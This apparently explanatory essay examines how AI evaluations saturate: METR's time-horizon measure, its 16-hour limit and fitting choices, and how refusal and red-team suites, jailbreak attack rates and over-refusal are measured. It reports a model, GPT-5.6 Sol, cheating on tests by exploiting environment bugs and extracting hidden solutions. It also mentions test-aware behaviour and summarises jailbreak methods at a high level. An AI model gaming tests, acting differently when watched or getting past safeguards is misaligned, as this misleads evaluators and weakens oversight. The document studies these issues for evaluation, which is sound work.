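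For each text, the evaluator takes the difference between two systems' human ratings and the difference between their metric scores, and then correlates the two sets of differences. With plenty of unrated texts, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% of the ratings and 0.7 saves about 49%. Because the calculation uses one pair of systems at a time, a terrible third system can't inflate the result. Gao and colleagues compare metrics by their average saving over all pairs of systems, but someone choosing a metric for strong systems should average over pairs of strong systems only.

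### Checking a test step by step

An evaluator can combine these methods into one check. The check needs criterion measurements for as many strong systems as possible, ideally from raters who don't know which system produced which output. Most of the ratings should go to systems that are close together in quality, because a few ratings are enough to identify a terrible one.

The next step is to find outliers. Mathur and colleagues use the median because extreme values barely affect it:

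MAD = 1.483 × median of |rating − median rating|

robust score = (rating − median rating) / MAD

The rule removes any system whose robust score is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose ten systems have ratings of 50, 52, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77. The median is 72.5 and the MAD is about 3.7, so the two lowest systems have robust scores of about −6.1 and −5.5. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, they would be only about 2.0 and 1.7 standard deviations below average, because they pull the mean down and inflate the standard deviation. The rule uses only human ratings. If it also removed systems on which the metric and the ratings disagree, it would discard the metric's mistakes.

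The evaluator can then calculate the correlation in windows that each contain the same number of systems, moving from the weakest systems to the strongest. Eight systems per window is a sensible minimum, because a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level with eight systems, and 0.95 with four. The windows should also cover similar spreads of ratings, or the evaluator should correct for the difference with the restriction-of-range formula.

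The evaluator then sorts pairs of strong systems by the gap in their test scores and counts how often the test disagrees with the criterion. The test may reverse the order, miss a real difference, or indicate a difference where the criterion shows none. The smallest gap at which these errors become acceptably rare is the smallest lead worth acting on. If even the largest gaps produce many errors, the evaluator should not use the test to rank strong systems.

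The last step is to check how the test scored the systems that the evaluator removed as outliers, because a screening test has to catch them. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a system that people rated far below the rest. Removing that system changed YiSi-2's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13, which matters little for ranking because both figures are poor. But anyone using YiSi-2 to reject bad systems would have accepted the worst one.

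An easy test can also fail to screen out weak models. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 fairly small models on recognising what a user wants, such as playing music or setting an alarm. The SNIPS benchmark has only seven possible requests, and 32 of the 41 models scored above 80% on it. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but 25.0% on MASSIVE, which has 60 possible requests and on which the best model scored 71.8%. Across all the tests, BLOOM-7B averaged about 20%.

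Other weak models besides BLOOM-7B also did well on SNIPS. Fifteen models averaged below 30% across the tests, but only nine of all 41 scored 80% or less on SNIPS, so at least six of those 15 would have passed an 80% mark. SNIPS does catch complete breakdowns, since the lowest score was 0.2%. Ganesh and colleagues recommend giving it less weight because it no longer separates current models, but these results also make it a doubtful screen for any product that has to recognise more than a handful of requests. For a smart-home device with seven commands, 91.4% might be good enough.

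## A worked case: METR's time-horizon suite and its 16-hour limit

METR's best-known measure is expressed in hours and has no maximum, so unlike a percentage score, it doesn't show how close a system is to the top of the test. Because METR has published its data and methods, outsiders can follow what happened to the measure as models reached the end of the range it can measure.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they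 solve several times faster than people do.

### From task results to a number of hours

Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds, and the hardest take about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task that takes about eight hours, in which the person has to speed up a Python tool for testing trades by writing custom code for graphics processors.

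METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. To each model's results METR fits the curve

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from the same two numbers:

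horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The curve is so shallow near its middle that if luck raises a model's success rate on long tasks by ten percentage points, its horizon can almost double.

### Very few long tasks

When METR released version 1.1 of the suite in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Reportedly, only five take 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

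Repeated attempts do little to make up for the shortage of long tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same outcome. The standard curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Forty attempts across five long tasks therefore provide something closer to five independent results than to forty. A model that solved three of the five tasks could have a true success rate on such tasks anywhere from 15% to 95%.

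METR expresses this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to the new sample and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

The method also explains why the intervals stretch so far upwards. If a model fails only three long tasks, each from a different family, about 5% of the resamples will contain none of those families. In these resamples almost nothing limits the horizon from above, and there are enough of them to set the upper end of the interval.

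### The estimates as models neared the end

The table shows METR's published estimates for five models on version 1.1. The first four rows predate a March 2026 correction to the fitting method.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
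| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 | 6.5 |

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, the leading scores bunch together near the ceiling. On METR's suite, Lee points out, the interval around the estimate widens instead, because the model fails too few tasks to put an upper bound on its ability. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

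Adding more long tasks does narrow the uncertainty in horizon estimates. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon under the earlier version of the suite and 2.3 times under version 1.1. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called the expanded suite nearly saturated.

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Readers can take a result above 16 hours as "at least 16", but such results can't reliably rank two models that are both past the limit. The warning is especially useful because the measure has no maximum, so the formula can return a horizon of hundreds of hours from a suite whose longest task takes about 30 hours.

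The Mythos Preview interval is narrower, as a proportion of its estimate, than the one for Opus 4.6, but this does not make the estimate more trustworthy. A bootstrap only resamples the tasks in the suite and assumes the shape of the curve, so the interval does not account for the possibility that 40-hour tasks are harder or easier than the curve implies.

Some results below 16 hours are also imprecise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was under the limit, but its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite must therefore stop being able to separate two close models well below the published limit.

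Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, however. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so the intervals overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better. An evaluator can make a paired comparison with METR's published data by resampling the same tasks for both models and calculating the ratio of their horizons each time.

### How better results can lower the estimate

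In a sensitivity analysis published in March 2026, METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

The cause is that the fit heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task, a single failure adds almost twice the penalty it would at 98%. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, so a shallower curve gave the lowest total penalty. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The next table shows both curves, reconstructed from their 50% and 80% horizons.

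| Human time for the task | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

At eight hours, the curves are three points apart. They differ more at 16 and 30 hours, where the suite has about five tasks for choosing between them.

For a model in the middle of the suite's range, many tasks lie on both sides of the 50% point, so any reasonable curve crosses 50% at about the same place. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's data was on one side, so its horizon depended on how the assumed curve continued past most of the data. Tasks that take a person a few minutes partly determined the shape of that curve. METR made the same change to other models' results, but only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially.

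### Other defensible analyses of the same results

METR's correction in March also shows this sensitivity. The original fit contained a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

METR then tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were below 12 hours. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting used the same slope for every model. METR's figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.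 But it predicted better across the suite as a whole, which is only weak evidence about the longest tasks.

Leaving out the public tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a model might have seen them in training. Using only the private tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but reduced it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

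METR considered the high scores legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind. Even if they are, almost five hours of the model's horizon depended on a handful of tasks.

Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated on average, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, although METR could not rule out a true effect of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

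| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | about 14 hours 30 minutes |
| Corrected fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected fit, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Corrected fit, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

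The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest, though all of them are based on the same model answers. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

Some corrections raise the estimate. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, although a failure after many hours suggests that the task is long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

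### When the grader decides between 11 hours and 270

Near the suite's upper limit, how evaluators score a few disputed passes can affect the time-horizon estimate more than which curve they fit. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions more often than any publicly tested model before it.

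If METR counted those attempts as failures, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* notes that this is beyond the range METR considers reliable. A summary by the website Tabbit (2026) lists an interval of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour figure. It also lists a third treatment, with a horizon of 71 hours and an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

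METR did not consider any of these figures a reliable measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating.

### What the lower bound supports, and what a trend line does not

An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is still informative. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She did not take the model's 12-hour figure literally, but a model that could handle only one-hour tasks would not get those results. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she considered that much too low.

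The exact lower bound is uncertain. The lowest estimate in the table above, 5 hours 20 minutes, is already at the bottom of the published interval, and it is a central estimate with its own uncertainty. The results for Opus 4.6 therefore support "several hours at least" more safely than "more than 5.3 hours".

Growth rates calculated from the newest models are much more fragile. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR had put at 5.3 hours. If that figure is right, the horizon doubled in the following time:

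| Horizon assumed for Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| 66 hours (upper end of the interval) | 3 weeks |
| 14.5 hours | 1.7 months |
| 12 hours | 2.1 months |
| 7.2 hours | 5.8 months |
| 5.3 hours (lower end of the interval) | no growth |

A trend over several years is more reliable, because each model has less influence on it and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on version 1.1. The two calculations used somewhat different sets of models, but METR attributes the change to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models.

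Extending the line past 16 hours also requires an assumption about tasks the suite doesn't contain. Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why tasks longer than those now available should follow the same straight line as the rest.

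They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting task difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's horizons. The order of the models may therefore be more trustworthy than the hours assigned to each.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons came from other writers, who had converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows that a line through the top points may reveal little about ordinary work. It doesn't show that METR's own measurements were wrong, because the converted figures are not measurements and work inside a company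 is messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

Someone who wants to use a model's work without checking it needs a success rate well above 50%. The formula can also give a 99% horizon, but that figure is almost worthless. It is about 19 seconds on the curve fitted to the real results for Opus 4.6 and about four minutes on the curve fitted to the altered results. The alteration moves the 99% horizon more than tenfold, though it moves the 50% horizon by only a quarter.

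An evaluator would need 299 independent tasks of one length, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of that length. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

They would also have to be almost free of faults. If faults capped measured success rates at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would fall to zero, but its 50% horizon would hardly change. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. This is plausible, but the suite cannot test it.

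### Longer tasks since the notice

The obvious remedy is to add tasks that take people weeks, but this is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find a good programmer who was free for a month. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes MirrorCode, a cheaper source of long tasks that METR built with the research group Epoch AI. A model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and current models can complete versions that would take a person weeks. But rebuilding a program from its behaviour is an unusually well-defined job, so models that succeed at it may not succeed at other projects of the same length.

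On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated suite includes tasks with much longer estimated human times than those in the original, and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well past the old 16-hour limit and Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, which supports her reading of the lower bound.

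Some of the new open-ended tasks have the opposite problem of being too hard. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. This shows a clear weakness, but the task cannot rank the models because they are all at its floor.

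## Red-team and refusal suites that most current models pass

METR's suite stopped separating the best models because they failed so few of its tasks. Many safety tests now also produce too few failures to separate them, though a model usually passes these tests by refusing.

A *refusal suite* is a fixed list of requests that a developer's policy forbids, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. The evaluator sends each one to the model, and a grader, usually another language model, marks the reply safe or unsafe. A *red-team suite* adds *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The result is either the share of safe replies or the attack success rate. A reply can be safe without being a refusal. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader checks only whether the output breaks policy, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give whatever help it safely could.

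A model without safeguards fails such a suite immediately, because it answers forbidden requests like any others. Even a model that complied with only one request in ten would have about a 1 in 50 trillion chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. Weak safeguards show up quickly too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to three open models. Vicuna-7B, an early model with little safety training, complied with 12, while Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B complied with none, according to the judge that checked how specific and convincing each answer was.

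### Current scores and the harder sets

OpenAI replaced its standard refusal test because of saturation. In the GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, it wrote that recent models scored close to perfect, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. It published the results once more, announced that it would soon stop, and switched to its Production Benchmarks, a harder set of longer conversations modelled on real use. On this set, the fast version of GPT-5 was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests for illicit help, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

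Newer tests have since become saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two tests because recent models had saturated them. Both measured resistance to *prompt injection*, an attempt to redirect a model through malicious instructions, for instance in a web page. On a newer prompt injection test, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated.

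Some jailbreak tests still separate models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from how a developer builds the test. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, so those earlier models are likely to score low on it. A new model could do better just by being vulnerable to different prompts.

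Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares five models on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The tests leave out the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. In the table, "API" means direct access through Anthropic's programming interface, and "chat" means its consumer service, which adds standing safety instructions.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, API | Safe replies to harmful requests, chat | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, chat |
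|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

All five API scores for harmful requests fall within 1.2 points, but the set is large enough to separate some of the models. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by 1.12 points, and their margins of error are only 0.13 and 0.16 points. Opus 5 gave unsafe replies about 44% more often than Opus 4.8. But the order depends on the setup, and among the four models available in both settings, Sonnet 5 is third on the API and first in the chat service.

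Anthropic's child-safety tests are less useful for ranking these models. On single requests through the API, four of the models gave safe replies 100% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 99.95% of the time. On conversations of several turns, all five scored between 86% and 89%, with margins of error of 3 to 5 points. These scores leave room for improvement but do not separate the models, which makes this a case of stagnation. Distinguishing 86% from 89% would take about 1,900 conversations per model, by the earlier formula for test length.

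### What zero failures can establish

If a model fails none of *n* independent prompts, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, a statistical approximation, zero failures in 300 prompts puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Models with very different failure rates can fall below that bound. The table compares a model that fails once in 1,000 requests with one that fails once in 100,000.

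| Prompts, with no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance that the 1-in-1,000 model scores zero | Chance that the 1-in-100,000 model scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% | 90% |

If one model fails about 1,000 times per million requests of this kind and another fails about 10 times, a test of 300 such prompts will find no failures in either model about three times in four. An evaluator would need roughly 8,000 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the models differ.

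The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that their automated grader missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks when compared with human labels. With that miss rate, zero recorded failures in 300 prompts would bound the true rate at 1.3% instead of 1%. More seriously, the bound applies only to requests like those on the list. Attackers look for requests that work, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

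The same arithmetic applies to the hours that human testers spend. Before Anthropic released Opus 5, one outside firm spent about 100 hours attacking its cybersecurity safeguards and completed one of the forbidden tasks. Another spent about 16 hours and completed none. If testers break the safeguards once per 100 hours on average, a 16-hour effort will find nothing 85% of the time, so the second firm's result adds little reassurance.

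### How repeated attempts change the picture

An attacker whose request fails can simply try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 63%. For the model that fails once in 1,000 requests, that chance is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. For the model that fails once in 100,000, it is 1% over 1,000 attempts.

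The number of attempts therefore works much like item difficulty. At one attempt per request, both models are safe more than 99.8% of the time. At 1,000 attempts, they stay safe on 37% and 99% of requests, and about a dozen requests would usually be enough to tell them apart. A dozen requests can still take up to 12,000 attempts per model, so the evaluator saves little computing time but has far fewer prompts to write. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra uses this approach, reporting how often the model avoids giving unsafe help across all *n* attacks, for different values of *n*.

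Nguyen and colleagues show that testing a model only once per request can be misleading. Llama 2-7B complied with none of their 50 plain requests when it was given one attempt at each. In a separate experiment, it answered each request 100 more times, and the same judge found at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the share of requests that drew useful harmful content may be lower.

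The formula can also exaggerate the danger. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every request has a 1% chance, or that one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 attempts at each request, the attack success rate would be 63% in the first case and still 1% in the second. An evaluator has to repeat individual requests to find out which is closer to the truth.

Grader errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader checks every reply and wrongly flags a random 1% of safe ones, then after 100 attempts at each request it will have flagged at least one reply for about 63% of requests, even if the model never fails.

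### Why attack success rates from different tests don't compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must be valid measurements of those quantities. Published comparisons often break the first condition by allowing different numbers of attempts. In one study, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%, but the new method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the established one on a single response. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

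Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 plain requests from another study and sent each one to Llama 2-7B 50 times, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. The attack success rate was 83% without any jailbreak. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

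Changing the attempt limits can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that repeatedly rewords a request with one that wraps it in a fictional scenario. Rewording led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses and the fictional scenario was allowed one. When both were allowed at most five, rewording trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the number of separate rewording searches, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

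Some of the requests may not be harmful. One of the 160 was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the developers' policies would forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. A model that answers harmless requests gets a worse safety score without being less safe.

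Judges can disagree almost completely about whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a judge that assessed the content of the answers counted 2.7%. The attacks ranked first of eight methods when judged by refusal phrases and last when judged by content. In a sample of 50 replies from Vicuna, 31 had only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps.

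Using the same judge for every model doesn't fully solve this, because its error rates may differ between models. The expected attack success rate is

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge had a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second.

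For very safe models, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. Timm and colleagues' grader had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, so true rates of 0.1% and 1% would produce measured rates of about 2.4% and 3.0%, making a tenfold difference look small. People therefore have to check the apparent successes before anyone can rank the safest models.

The date of a test also matters, because developers can change the filters around a model without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports scores that change from one day to the next. A fair comparison therefore needs a shared protocol, tests run at about the same time, and the judge's error rates for each model.

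### Measures with more range

One alternative is to measure how much effort it takes to break a model. Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, did this for four models in July 2026. They combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. An attack counted as *universal* if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per field and ran only the promising attacks on all 72 requests in a field. They also sent all 360 requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak.

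| Model | Plain requests answered at least once, of 360 | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had identical scores on plain requests, but one cost at least 50 times as much to break as the other. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of expert attacks were universal, compared with 1.8% of random ones.

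The dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and they change with the attacker's strategy. In a more detailed cost estimate, an attacker who skips the quick trial on eight requests pays a median of $925 per field for Grok 4.5 instead of $164. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

This scale also has an upper limit, so it cannot rank the two models for which the search found no universal jailbreak. Their cost of "more than $14,000" comes from the rule of three, so it reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried, not how hard either model is to jailbreak. If the 1,000 random attacks were representative, up to 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still work, which would be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. In biology, the random search found none for any of the four models, so it could not separate even Grok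 4.5 from Claude Fable 5.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the result a floor, not a clean bill of health. That caution was justified, since AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The jailbreak doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because testers may not have attacked both equally hard.

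Testers can also measure how long they take to break a system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Time has no fixed maximum, but a single break gives a very imprecise estimate. If breaks occur at random at a constant rate, one break after 7 hours is compatible with an average time of about 2 hours to more than 270 hours.

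Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, the chemical-weapons figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon would be 13% and 44% over ten attempts, and 76% and 99.7% over 100. Allowing too many attempts can therefore hide a difference between models, as can allowing too few.

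Separating 1.4% from 2.3% on this scale would still take about 3,500 independent attempts per model. Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and one in November collected 5.7 million attempts. Break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. However, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants produced all 157,308 breaks, an average of about 133 each. Attempts by one person tend to reuse the same ideas, so the results are less precise than 5.7 million independent attempts would give.

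### Scores that reward refusing harmless requests

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal suite, so developers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. In Anthropic's chat service, Sonnet 5 had both the highest rate of safe replies (99.20%) and the highest rate of over-refusal (1.54%). Out of 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, it would give about 8 unsafe replies and refuse 1,540 harmless requests. Opus 5 would give about 15 unsafe replies and refuse 470 harmless requests. Which model is better depends on how harmful an unsafe reply is compared with a needless refusal.

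A higher safety score may only mean that the developer has made the model more cautious. Better judgement should improve both measures, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both.

Over-refusal scores have the same weakness as other fixed tests, because they depend on the requests and on which safeguards are active. Claude Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of Anthropic's harmless requests on the API, without production filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that with those filters on, the model refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in ordinary capability tests by the evaluation firm Vals AI.

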